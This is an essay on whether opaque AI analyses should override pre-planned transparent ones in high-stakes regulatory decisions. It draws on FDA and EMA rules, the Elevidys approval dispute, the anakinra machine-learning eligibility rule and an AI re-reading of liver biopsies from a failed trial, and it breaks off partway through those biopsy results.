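# Whether Opaque AI Methods Should Override Transparent Ones in High-Stakes Analysis

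## How regulators rank analyses, and what it means to override one

People who decide whether a medicine works, where a hurricane will land or whether an X-ray shows cancer can usually analyse the same data with more than one method. A method is transparent if a competent reviewer can follow, repeat and criticise its steps. It is opaque if no reviewer can trace and check the path from data to result, even with the computer code. Many AI models are opaque, and on some tasks they are more accurate than the transparent methods. Sometimes the two kinds of method disagree. One method overrides another when its result decides a question that the other would otherwise have decided differently.

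Suppose a company seeking approval for a new drug runs a trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo. The company's pre-planned analysis finds no convincing benefit. An AI model then analyzes the same data and finds that the drug worked. The model has a good record on earlier trials, but nobody can fully explain how it reached its answer. The regulator must decide whether to believe the model's result.

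Regulators had a rule for conflicts between analyses long before AI. The conclusion rests on the planned analysis, and all others rank below it. The main reason for the rule has little to do with whether anyone can understand the competing method.

### Why one analysis comes first

The standard statement of the rule is FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of a guideline for drug applications in Europe, Japan and the United States. Under E9, the sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial) writes a protocol before the trial starts. The protocol usually names one primary variable, the outcome by which the drug will be judged, and sets out the main features of its analysis. Statisticians may adjust the plan once the data are in, but only while they are blind, meaning they do not know who received the drug. They then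 close the plan, record when they did so and break the blind. Only analyses envisaged in the protocol can count as confirmatory. The FDA considers it almost always unacceptable to change the primary variable after the blind is broken, because the resulting biases are hard to assess.

Other analyses can support the main result, test its weak points or suggest a hypothesis for the next trial. E9 also covers a small version of the AI case. Suppose that, by chance, one group has sicker patients and nobody planned a correction for it. Under E9, the sponsor should run an extra analysis that adjusts for the imbalance and, if the conclusion changes, discuss the difference in the trial report. No provision in E9 lets the sponsor replace the planned result with the adjusted one without disclosing it.

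Running two tests and reporting whichever comes out better can nearly double the chance of a false positive, a finding of an effect where none exists. A single test at the 5% level gives a false positive in at most 5 of every 100 trials of a useless drug. If two such tests are independent, the chance that neither gives a false positive is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. The FDA rounds this to about 10% in a passage quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives lower rates, about 5% for two independent tests, 7% for three and 22% for ten, because it counts only errors in the drug's favour, which are half of the total.

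Two analyses of the same patients are rarely independent, and the more alike they are, the less the second one adds to the chance of a false positive. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 10% minus the chance that both do. For independent tests, that overlap is 0.25%, so the combined rate is 9.75%. If half of one test's false positives are also false positives on the other, the overlap is 2.5% and the combined rate is 7.5%. If the tests always give false positives together, the combined rate is 5%. An AI model that measures the same outcome in the same patients as the standard analysis will probably bring the combined rate towards the lower end of this range, so a single extra analysis adds less risk than the textbook figure for independent tests suggests. Unreported analyses are a bigger danger. An analyst with modern software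 can try dozens of models in an afternoon, and experiments on analysts' freedom of choice have shown that their answers can differ widely.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the methods work inside. If the sponsor names an opaque model as the primary analysis in advance, freezes it and builds a valid test on its output, the false positive rate stays at 5%. A simple comparison of averages has no such guarantee if the analyst picks it after seeing the data. Sponsors can also plan more than one test in advance. Under the Bonferroni method, one of several that the FDA describes, they split the 5% and run each of two tests at 2.5%. Or they put the tests in a fixed order and go on to the next one only if the previous one succeeded. The calculation is therefore a reason not to choose a method late, but it leaves open whether an opaque method could be the primary analysis from the start.

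The FDA itself points out that a trial can miss its target even when the drug works, for example because it enrolled too few patients. A regulator who never looks past the planned analysis will therefore reject some effective drugs. This strengthens the case for the AI model, because if the model really does extract more from the same data, ignoring it can deny patients drugs that would help them.

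### Two kinds of disagreement

Before anyone asks which of two analyses is right, it helps to check that they are answers to the same question. Often they are not. In 2021 the FDA adopted an addendum to E9, FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which requires more precision about what a trial is meant to estimate. The exact target is the estimand. It is separate from the estimator, the method of calculation, and from the estimate, the number that comes out. Drury et al. (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, list five components:

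- the treatments under comparison
- the population of patients
- the variable, or endpoint, that the trial records for each patient
- the handling of intercurrent events, which are things that happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means, or whether it exists at all
- the summary measure that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages

Most of the difficulty comes from intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect how the results can be interpreted. In a twelve-week trial of a painkiller, for example, a patient's pain might become so bad in week 8 that the doctor adds a second, "rescue" painkiller. The FDA describes five strategies for handling such an event, and each changes the question being studied.

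| Strategy | What the trial estimates |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Pain at week 12, with or without the rescue drug |
| Hypothetical | Pain at week 12 if the rescue drug had not been available |
| Composite | Success or failure, where needing the rescue drug counts as failure |
| While on treatment | Pain up to the moment of rescue |
| Principal stratum | The effect among patients who would not need rescue on either treatment |

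Suppose patients on placebo take the rescue drug far more often than patients on the treatment. By week 12 the two groups may report the same pain, so a treatment-policy analysis would find no difference. A hypothetical analysis of the same trial may find a large difference without either analyst having made a mistake.

The addendum also distinguishes two kinds of additional analysis. A sensitivity analysis keeps the same estimand but varies the assumptions behind the main method. In a tipping-point analysis, for example, statisticians work out how badly patients with missing data would have to have done for the conclusion to change. A supplementary analysis is any further analysis done to understand the data better. The FDA generally gives supplementary analyses lower priority once the sponsor and regulator have agreed on the estimand and the sensitivity analyses have supported the main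 result.

If the AI model that found a benefit measured a different outcome, or concentrated on patients who could tolerate the drug, then it and the planned analysis may both be correct. Doctors and regulators must then decide which question the approval should depend on by judging what matters to patients, and the model's accuracy cannot settle that. If the model and the planned analysis share all five attributes and still disagree, they cannot both be close to the truth. Only in that case is the dispute about which method is right, and the model's track record becomes an argument for letting its result override the planned analysis.

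Opacity makes this sorting harder. A statistician can usually write down the five attributes of a conventional analysis in a few lines. A model that draws on everything in a patient's file may give some patients more weight than others, or may use measurements taken after treatment started. E9 warns against adjusting the main analysis for such measurements, since the drug may have changed them. A reviewer who cannot see what the model used may be unable to tell whether it gives a better answer to the same question or answers a different question.

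### What makes a method opaque

In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone distinguishes three problems that the term "black box" covers. Some systems are so complex that even their builders cannot explain a particular output. Others are understandable to someone with statistical training, but the people they affect and those people's lawyers lack that training. Still others are secret because a vendor or an agency has decided to keep them so.

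Only technical complexity can make a method opaque to a competent reviewer who has full access, and it does not always do so. The standard way to analyse scores from repeated clinic visits, a mixed model for repeated measures, involves a good deal of algebra, but a statistician can state every assumption in it, change one and see what happens. A large neural network can be opaque even if its owner publishes all of its millions of numerical weights. Anyone can then rerun the calculations, but the weights do not give reasons that a reviewer could dispute. Opacity caused by trade secrecy is simpler to fix, because the owner can disclose the method.

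Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. According to a lawsuit, roughly nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The company could have reported both figures without releasing any code. Cofone concludes that opacity is a problem of governance, not a fact about technology. That seems right for nH Predict but is too strong as a general claim, because a neural network's weights, even when disclosed, don't give people reasons for its output that they can assess.

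The appeal figures also point to a distinction that matters in every field where opaque and transparent methods compete. Legibility is the degree to which the people who must answer for a decision can check what lies behind it, and they can check either the process or the result. If a machine reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the result is legible even if the process is not, because anyone can check the multiplication with a pencil in a minute. Forecasts become legible later, once the event has happened and people can score them.

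A trial's treatment effect is at the other extreme, because no one can observe the true effect and compare it with the estimate. Each patient received either the drug or the placebo, and no one knows what would have happened on the other treatment. A second trial helps, but it takes years and produces only another estimate. Because regulators have so little chance to check the result, they check the process, and a dated plan is the easiest part of the process to check.

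### An override without AI

A decision-maker can set the ranking aside even when no AI is involved. In June 2024 the FDA widened its approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy, even though the trial meant to confirm its benefit had missed its primary endpoint. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for biological products, overruled the agency's reviewers, who had recommended rejection.

Elevidys is Sarepta Therapeutics' treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that affects about one boy in 5,000. Patients lack working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. They lose the ability to walk between the ages of 10 and 14, according to Thomas Zhou, the FDA's statistical reviewer. A single infusion of Elevidys delivers a gene for a shortened version of the protein, micro-dystrophin. BioPharma Dive reported that Marks had already overruled reviewers once, in 2023, to grant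 accelerated approval for 4- and 5-year-olds who could walk. Accelerated approval can rest on a surrogate, a measurement that officials consider reasonably likely to predict a benefit that patients would notice. Here the surrogate was the amount of micro-dystrophin in muscle after 12 weeks. An outside advisory committee had backed the approval by eight votes to six. As a condition of approval, Sarepta had to complete a larger trial, Study 301, to verify the benefit.

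Study 301 randomised 125 boys aged 4 to 7. Its primary endpoint was the change over a year in the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, a scored series of movement tasks, and it was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 2.2 points. According to FDA's *Office Director Memorandum*, the treated boys improved by 2.57 points and the boys on placebo by 1.92. The p-value for this 0.65-point difference was 0.2441, well above the plan's threshold of 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.45 to 1.74, was entirely below the 2.2 points that the trial was designed to detect.

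On secondary endpoints, treated boys got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster relative to placebo (p = 0.0025), covered 10 metres 0.42 seconds faster (p = 0.0048) and climbed four steps 0.36 seconds faster (p = 0.0412). Zhou drew no statistical inference from these results because the primary endpoint had failed and the plan did not control the error rate for other endpoints. Zhou also noted that the 10-metre result conflicted with the earlier randomised trial, Study 102, which had missed its own primary endpoint. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, who headed the office of clinical evaluation, agreed with the reviewers and called the secondary findings "potentially hypothesis generating".

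In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks accepted that the primary endpoint had failed but found the other evidence "compelling". His best argument is that Study 301 would have succeeded if Sarepta had picked time to rise from the floor as the primary endpoint. The FDA had recently approved one Duchenne drug on that measure and another on the four-stair climb, each the primary endpoint of its own trial. Marks added that the gains in rising and in the 10-metre test appeared in both age groups, that the therapy has a plausible mechanism, that a blood marker of muscle damage had fallen sharply and that patients had few alternatives.

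The secondary results are hard to explain by chance alone. The trial had one primary endpoint and nine listed secondary ones. If the plan had split the 5% significance level equally among all ten, each would have faced a threshold of 0.005, and both the time to rise and the 10-metre test would have passed, the latter barely. But the plan had no such rule, and choosing a correction once the p-values are known is one more after-the-fact decision. The calculation supports running a new trial with time to rise as its primary endpoint. Fashoyin-Aje proposed something similar, a further controlled trial in the boys most likely to benefit. Broad approval, Fashoyin-Aje warned, would make such a trial very hard to carry out, so an override can remove the chance to find out whether it was correct.

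The evidence on micro-dystrophin shows how much an unplanned analysis leaves to interpretation. Sarepta had muscle samples from only 17 treated boys in Study 301. Fashoyin-Aje compared their protein levels with the North Star score, saw a negative trend if anything, and judged the data inconclusive. Marks cited a moderate correlation with the 10-metre test and the stair climb, where protein levels accounted for about a third of the variation. The memo's summary also lists time to rise as correlated, although its data section reports no clear correlation. The clinical reviewers, quoted by MedCity News, wrote that "the totality of the data" did not amount to substantial evidence, while Marks relied on the totality of the evidence to reach the opposite conclusion.

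The reviewers and the director had the same figures from the same mixed model, and Zhou had verified the main ones, so their dispute was not about method. They disagreed about which outcome should count and how much weight to give an unplanned finding. FDA guidance does not bind the agency, and the law requires "substantial evidence" without specifying a p-value, so Marks could use his judgement. Because every step was transparent, outsiders can see where the disagreement lay. If the favourable result had come from an opaque model, the two sides would still have argued about choosing an outcome late, and they would also have argued about what the model had measured.

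The 2024 decision gave full approval for patients aged 4 and over who can walk, and accelerated approval for those who cannot. For the second group, Sarepta's application included data on eight people and no randomised comparison. In 2025 two teenage boys from this group died of acute liver failure after treatment. That November, after Marks had left the agency, the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the label and restricted the therapy to patients who can walk. The deaths mean that the patients with the least evidence of benefit faced a risk that the trials had not revealed. They do not show that the reviewers were right about efficacy, and Fashoyin-Aje had considered the known risks acceptable.

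Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, reported that sales of Elevidys were falling and competitors were emerging by July 2026. That September, Lee (2026) was still pressing the FDA for proof that the surrogate, micro-dystrophin, predicts clinical benefit, in *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne*, an opinion column on the partisan site PJ Media.

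## The rules European and American drug regulators set for AI evidence

Regulators in Europe and the United States have begun to set conditions for analyses that nobody can fully follow, unlike the one in the Elevidys dispute, which the FDA's reviewers and Marks could all follow but disagreed about. Both agencies still rank planned analyses above unplanned ones. Both have also added tests that an AI model should pass before its output can support an application, but only the European agency has stated a preference for transparent models.

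### Europe's conditional preference

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, set out its position in *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). The paper describes the agency's current thinking and is not formal guidance, according to the slides *AI in clinical trials* by Gabriel Westman, who heads AI at Sweden's medicines agency and belongs to the EMA working party that led the work.

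EMA applies more scrutiny to AI when an error could affect a patient's safety (high patient risk) or when the output could substantially affect a decision about the medicine (high regulatory impact). A model that chooses doses in a small early trial can injure a patient even if its results carry little weight in the final application. A model that re-scores stored scans after a trial has ended cannot affect how those patients were treated, but its results may determine whether the drug reaches the market. A model that searches for promising molecules may fall into neither category if its failures harm only the developer.

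EMA treats any AI model that transforms, analyses or interprets trial data as part of the statistical analysis, so the existing guidelines on trial statistics apply to it. In a late-stage trial, the sponsor must freeze the model and the steps that prepare the data before anyone breaks the blind, and must document both in the statistical analysis plan. The preparation steps are included because a decision to drop blurred images or fill in missing values can change a result as much as the model can. If the sponsor makes an unplanned change to the model or the preparation steps after opening the data, EMA regards the results as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. It does not accept models that keep learning during a late-stage trial, but it allows models used for safety monitoring after approval to keep learning from new reports of side effects.

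Under these rules, the AI model that found a benefit in a failed trial could not justify approving the drug if the sponsor decided to run the model only after seeing the result of the planned analysis. This would be true however accurate or opaque the model was.

EMA also wants proof that the model works on new data. Developers normally hold back part of their data as a test set and score the finished model on it once. If they revise the model after seeing the score, they need a fresh test set. For uses with high regulatory impact, EMA asks for a prospective test, which uses data that did not yet exist when the developers built the model, from patients like those in the planned trial. Its concern is leakage, in which information from the test cases influences the model's development. For example, one patient may appear in two databases, or the developers may already know how earlier studies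 turned out. A good record on old trials is therefore weaker evidence than a good record on trials that reported after the developers froze the model. EMA considers prospective testing particularly necessary for opaque models in late-stage trials, while Westman accepts held-back historical data for low-risk uses.

In a short passage on interpretability, EMA says it prefers transparent models to strengthen "procedural fairness, accountability and prevention of bias". It does not give accuracy as a reason, and it acknowledges that several of the best-performing types of model reveal little about how they work. It may accept a black-box model if the developer shows that the performance or robustness of transparent models is unsatisfactory.

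Westman's summary states the same condition. Transparent models are preferable "everything else being equal", but a black box may be acceptable if the developer needs one to reach satisfactory performance or robustness. The black box then has to pass "a more rigid validation/test protocol". A gain in accuracy is therefore not enough. Suppose a transparent model classifies 90% of scans correctly and a neural network classifies 94% correctly. If 90% is good enough for the trial, the developer does not need the network, so the condition is not met. If the trial needs 93%, EMA may accept the network after stricter testing. Neither text gives a number for satisfactory performance, so a developer could argue that anything short of the best available accuracy is unsatisfactory.

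A developer who uses a black box should give EMA a general rationale, details of the model's structure and tuning, its test results, and a plan for monitoring it and managing the risks of its opacity. EMA recommends discussing the model with the agency through scientific advice or qualification, which is a formal opinion on a method for a stated use. It has since qualified an AI tool for reading liver biopsies. Developers should also apply explanation techniques wherever possible. One of these, LIME, fits a simple model that approximates how the black box behaves around a single prediction. A reviewer can read the simple model, but it is a different model from the one that produced the result.

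### The FDA's seven steps

The American counterpart is the FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025). By then, the agency's drug centre had received more than 500 submissions with AI components. The draft covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used for drug discovery or office work. The FDA took the draft's central ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Under that approach, the sponsor has to establish a model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance, for one specific job rather than in general.

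In step 1 the sponsor defines the question. The FDA's example is a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The sponsor now asks which participants can safely go home. In step 2 the sponsor defines the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope. In the example, an AI model predicts each participant's risk from laboratory values and other facts recorded before treatment, and the decision is based on that prediction alone.

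In step 3 the sponsor assesses the model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong answer would be. For Drug A, the influence is high because the decision rests on the model alone, and the consequence is high because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

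The FDA's second example is a camera system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong fill can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also independently measure a sample from each batch, so the system's influence is low, and the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

The same model can fall into any of the three levels, depending on what it is used for. The first row below is the FDA's Drug A case, and the other two are variations on it.

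| Job of the Drug A model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides who goes home | High | High | High |
| Doctors decide who goes home from established tests, with the model's score as a minor extra | Low | High | Medium |
| Everyone stays in hospital, and the score helps staff decide who gets a routine reminder call later | Low | Low | Low |

Using a model as supporting evidence instead of sole evidence lowers its influence on the decision but doesn't change the consequence rating, because the FDA bases that rating on the question, not on how the sponsor uses the model. When a wrong answer could kill someone, a supporting role lowers the model's risk only to medium. The risk is low only if the model also helps answer a less dangerous question.

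The rating determines how much proof the FDA expects. In step 4, the sponsor writes a plan for testing the model. The plan covers the model's inputs, structure and training data, the reasons for choosing the approach, and how the sponsor will measure performance on independent data, with confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test the two together. The FDA may ask for very little of this if the model is low-risk, or for all of it and more if the model is high-risk. The sponsor carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results, including any departures from it, in step 6.

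Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its job. If it isn't, the sponsor can reduce its influence by adding other kinds of evidence, test it more rigorously or develop it with more data, introduce controls to limit the risk, or change the modelling approach. The remaining option is to reject or revise the proposed use.

The FDA endorses no particular technique and does not ask sponsors to try a transparent model first. Because it recognises that people may struggle to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, it calls for "methodological transparency", a detailed account of how the developers built the model. A sponsor could provide this account for a neural network whose individual outputs nobody can explain. The EMA would also ask why an interpretable model would not suffice.

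### A draft and ten shared principles

The FDA had not finalised the guidance by mid-2026. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page from the FDA's drug centre, still listed it as a draft in June, and the US health department's portal did the same in July. Also in July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as its drug centre's contact for the draft, told Bilodeau it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are". The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Under an executive order to federal agencies, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so readers may need the new term to find a final version.

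EMA and the FDA published a joint list of ten principles on 14 January 2026 (Al-Faruque, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, 2026). Much of EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) repeats earlier advice to follow the relevant standards, document the data, match the testing to the risk and keep monitoring the model. The main addition is a shared vocabulary, as EMA has now signed a text built around context of use and model risk, the two central ideas in the FDA's draft. The principles also include giving users and patients plain-language information about a model's performance and limits.

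The joint text is less strict about opacity than EMA's own paper. It lists "interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance" as factors for developers to consider, without ranking them. It omits EMA's condition that a developer should first show transparent models to be unsatisfactory.

### How the FDA used machine learning for anakinra

Before it wrote the draft, the FDA had used machine learning in its own decision to authorise emergency use of anakinra, an anti-inflammatory drug, for certain adults in hospital with COVID-19 pneumonia. It issued the authorisation on 8 November 2022. According to the FDA's *Using Machine Learning to Identify a Suitable Patient Population for Anakinra*, this was the first time its drug centre had used machine learning for a regulatory decision.

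The main evidence for anakinra came from SAVE-MORE, a randomised, placebo-controlled trial at 37 sites in two countries. To enter the trial, patients needed at least 6 nanograms per millilitre of suPAR in their blood. This protein rises in people with COVID-19 and may predict how ill they will become. The European approval uses the same threshold (Kyriazopoulou, Poulakou and colleagues, 2023, *A new score to predict severe respiratory failure and guide anakinra treatment*). American hospitals had no approved commercial test for suPAR, so their doctors could not tell which patients resembled those in the trial. The FDA's reviewers needed a substitute based on data that hospitals already record.

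They started with 30 variables recorded at the beginning of the trial and applied two methods independently. Elastic net regression shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables, often to zero, and leaves a short list that a statistician can read. The other method, an artificial neural network, is much harder to inspect. It selected variables too, along with a cut-off for each. Both methods arrived at the same criteria. The team aimed to find as many high-suPAR patients as possible while making sure that at least 95% of those selected really had high suPAR, according to *Scoping review of the role of pharmacometrics in model-informed drug development*. Under the final rule, a patient qualifies by meeting at least three of eight criteria:

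- age 75 or over
- severe pneumonia by the World Health Organization's definition
- current or past smoking
- a score of 3 or more on SOFA, a scale of organ failure
- a ratio of at least 7 between two types of white blood cell, neutrophils and lymphocytes
- haemoglobin of 10.5 grams per decilitre or less
- a past ischaemic stroke
- blood urea of at least 50 milligrams per decilitre, or a history of kidney disease

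A 78-year-old former smoker with severe pneumonia qualifies, but a 60-year-old with the same smoking history and pneumonia meets only two criteria and would need a third. Doctors can apply the rule by hand and critics can dispute any part of it, so it is a transparent method even though a neural network helped to produce it.

The FDA required the company to keep testing the rule after the authorisation. The FDA review *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for Kineret (Anakinra)* (2024) reports the results. They come from SAVE (a separate study of anakinra with no placebo group) together with comparison patients, and from a Greek registry of patients with respiratory infections.

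| Patients | Number | Share with high suPAR | Share of high-suPAR patients the rule found | Share of selected patients who had high suPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVE, interim data used in 2022 | 334 | 76% | 38.9% | 93.4% |
| SAVE, later data | 967 | 96% | 47.8% | 99.6% |
| Greek registry | 266 | 56% | 88.7% | 85.3% |

In both sets of SAVE data, the rule missed more than half of the patients it was meant to find. The FDA acknowledged this low sensitivity. It also compared anakinra with placebo in SAVE-MORE patients who met the rule and in those who did not. In both groups, patients on anakinra had lower odds of more severe disease. The reviewers treated this analysis as exploratory and considered it unclear whether the rule excluded patients who would benefit from the drug.

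The 99.6% is less impressive than it looks because 926 of the 967 patients in that group had high suPAR, so selecting everybody would have been right 96% of the time. The rule wrongly selected 2 of the 41 patients with low suPAR, or 5%, but 41 patients are too few for a precise estimate of that error rate. In the registry, it wrongly selected 23 of 116, or 20%.

The registry is an example of distribution shift, in which the cases a method is used on differ from those it was built or tested on. The FDA's reviewers suggested that the more varied population might explain the weaker result, and because the rule is simple, a reader can see how. Among registry patients with low suPAR, 38% were 75 or over, compared with 3% in the SAVE data, and 38% smoked, compared with 7%. Many of them therefore met one or two of the rule's criteria for reasons that may have had little to do with suPAR. A reviewer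 who had only a neural network's output would have found this much harder to work out.

In *Anakinra authorized to treat severe coronavirus disease 2019*, critics of the authorisation objected to the design of SAVE-MORE and to treating COVID-19 by suppressing inflammation. Better predictions of suPAR would not have answered either objection. The FDA used machine learning to decide which patients resembled those in the trial, and relied on the randomised trial to judge whether the drug worked. Whether a patient resembles those in the trial has a ground truth, an agreed standard for scoring answers, because laboratories in other countries could measure suPAR. The FDA also never had to choose between its two methods, because both produced the same criteria.

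### When the AI result and the standard result conflict

The EMA's paper, the FDA's draft and the joint principles all lack a rule for which result takes precedence when an accepted AI analysis and the standard analysis disagree.

EMA treats AI as part of the statistical analysis, so under older rules the analysis plan determines whether the AI result or the standard result takes priority. If the sponsor named the AI analysis as primary and met the conditions for it, the AI result determines whether the trial succeeded. If the plan lists the AI analysis as supportive, the standard result does. If the model only supplies a prediction that the standard analysis adjusts for, the trial produces a single primary result.

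The plan does not settle how much a regulator should trust the primary analysis. If an accepted AI model serves as the primary analysis and finds a benefit, while a conventional analysis with the same estimand finds none, the trial has formally succeeded. A reviewer would still want to know why a method that anyone can check found no benefit, and neither agency explains how much the conventional result should count against approval.

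The FDA's step 7 has a similar gap. A sponsor whose model is not credible enough can add other evidence, which helps if that evidence agrees with the model. In the vial example, the camera might pass a batch while the hand-measured sample turns out to be underfilled. A footnote makes the manufacturer's quality control unit ultimately responsible for the product, so that unit must decide, but the draft has no rule for which reading to act on.

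The risk scheme bears on overrides, although the FDA does not say so. A model submitted as supportive evidence has low influence, and the sponsor will have tested it to the standard for that role. If officials then let it overturn the main result, its influence becomes high, and the earlier tests may no longer be enough. The sponsor would have to define a new context of use and reassess the model, already knowing which answer would win approval. A sponsor who wants the AI result to be able to override the main one should therefore state this in the plan, and test the model for that role, before unblinding the trial.

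## An AI that re-read the biopsies of a failed liver drug trial

Neither agency has a rule for an AI result that contradicts the standard one, which has already happened in trials of liver drugs. AIM-NASH, software from the Boston company PathAI, scores biopsy slides on the same scale pathologists use. PathAI and several drug companies have run it on slides from finished trials, some of which had failed. In one of the failed trials, the drug beat placebo by a statistically significant margin under the software's scores but not under the pathologist's.

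There is more reason to believe the new result here than in the Elevidys dispute, where Marks had to give weight to outcomes other than the trial's primary endpoint. A second reading of the slides can keep the same patients, biopsies and endpoint and change only the reader. Human readers also disagree about these slides often enough to hide a real effect.

### How pathologists score a liver biopsy

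MASH, short for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis and formerly known as NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and leads to inflammation and scarring. It can end in cirrhosis, liver cancer or a transplant, but this takes years. Drug trials therefore rely on biopsies. A doctor removes a sliver of liver before treatment and another one months later, and a pathologist scores four features on each:

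- steatosis, or fat in the liver cells, from 0 to 3
- lobular inflammation, from 0 to 3
- ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2
- fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis)

The first three scores add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. Trials usually admit patients with an activity score of at least 4, including at least one point for each feature. A patient meets the standard fibrosis endpoint if fibrosis falls by at least one stage and MASH does not worsen. A patient meets the other standard endpoint, resolution, if ballooning falls to 0 and inflammation to 0 or 1, and fibrosis does not worsen. A one-point difference on one slide can therefore decide whether a patient counts as a responder.

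Pathologists' scores often differ by one point. The table shows how often they were identical in a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues, which both PathAI and the European regulator use as a reference.

| Feature | Two pathologists agreed | One pathologist agreed with their own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 63% | 72% |
| Lobular inflammation | 60% | 55% |
| Ballooning | 63% | 70% |
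| Fibrosis | 51% | 72% |

Other studies found better agreement, especially on fibrosis. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) suggests that Davison's figures may be close to a worst case. Even in those other studies, agreement on inflammation and ballooning was only moderate, and years of training pathologists have not fixed the problem.

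### Why noisy reading hides a drug's effect

Suppose 30% of patients on a drug truly respond, compared with 15% on placebo. Suppose also that the pathologist correctly identifies 80% of true responders (a sensitivity of 80%) but wrongly counts 15% of non-responders as responders (a specificity of 85%).

Of every 100 patients on the drug, 30 truly respond and the pathologist finds 24 of them. Another 10.5 of the 70 non-responders slip in by mistake, which makes an observed response rate of 34.5%. On placebo, the pathologist finds 12 of the 15 true responders and adds 12.75 false ones, for a rate of 24.75%. The real difference of 15 points has shrunk to 9.75. In general:

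observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.65, and statistical power falls by a larger proportion. By the usual approximation, a trial with 158 patients per group has a 90% chance of detecting the full 15-point difference. With this pathologist, the chance falls to about 48%, and the company would need about 456 patients per group to get back to 90%.

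If errors of this kind are equally common in both groups, they do not make a useless drug look effective more often than the 5% that the test allows. When the drug does nothing, the true response rates are equal and the errors change both by the same amount. A more accurate reader therefore makes a real effect easier to detect without adding false positives, as long as the sponsor chooses the reader in advance. The errors might differ between groups if a drug that clears fat from the liver also changes how the remaining scar tissue looks, because a person or a program could then systematically misread the treated patients' biopsies.

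### How AIM-NASH turns a slide into a score

*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software works. A technician scans two slices of each biopsy, one stained to show the cells and the other to show scar tissue. A convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns from small patches of an image, finds folds and blurred areas so that the software can ignore them. More of these networks then label every remaining pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooned cell, scar or something else. For the version that went to EMA, 76 pathologists marked 116,346 examples for these networks to learn from.

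The software then groups hundreds of thousands of pixel labels into a few thousand clusters and links each cluster to its five nearest neighbours. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections between items, predicts a score from the linked clusters. The layout matters because a fibrosis stage depends on where the scars run as well as how much scarring there is.

PathAI trained the graph network on slides that pathologists had scored individually. Some pathologists habitually score higher than others, so the network learned a separate correction for each pathologist during training. In use, the software drops the corrections and reports only the network's underlying estimate, which is roughly the score these experts would give if their personal habits cancelled out. Internally, the estimate is a continuous number, which the software sorts into bins. For steatosis, any value from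 1 to 2 becomes grade 1.

A pathologist can display the pixel labels as a coloured overlay on the slide and see mistakes, such as a healthy cell marked as ballooned. No similar display shows why the graph network chose stage 3 instead of stage 2, so a reviewer can check the labels much better than how the network used them to choose a stage. In PathAI's main validation study, pathologists rated the overlays useful or very useful between 35% and 44% of the time, depending on the feature, and were most often neutral.

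### What the software found in ATLAS

ATLAS, a mid-stage trial sponsored by Gilead, tested two drugs, cilofexor and firsocostat, in patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis. No treatment group did significantly better than placebo on the primary endpoint, which was improvement in fibrosis without worsening of MASH. Biopsies improved most in the group that took both drugs. Iyer and colleagues, who included staff of PathAI and Gilead, later ran AIM-NASH on slides from this group and the placebo group, with no pathologist reviewing the scores. They compared the AI's scores with those of the central reader, the pathologist whose scores were used in the trial.

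| Endpoint | Responders on both drugs, AI | Responders on both drugs, central reader | P-value against placebo, AI | P-value against placebo, central reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrosis improvement (primary) | 27% | 19% | 0.152 | 0.196 |
| MASH resolution | 24% | 5% | 0.101 | 0.155 |
| Activity score down by 2 or more | 60% | 35% | 0.0006 | 0.005 |

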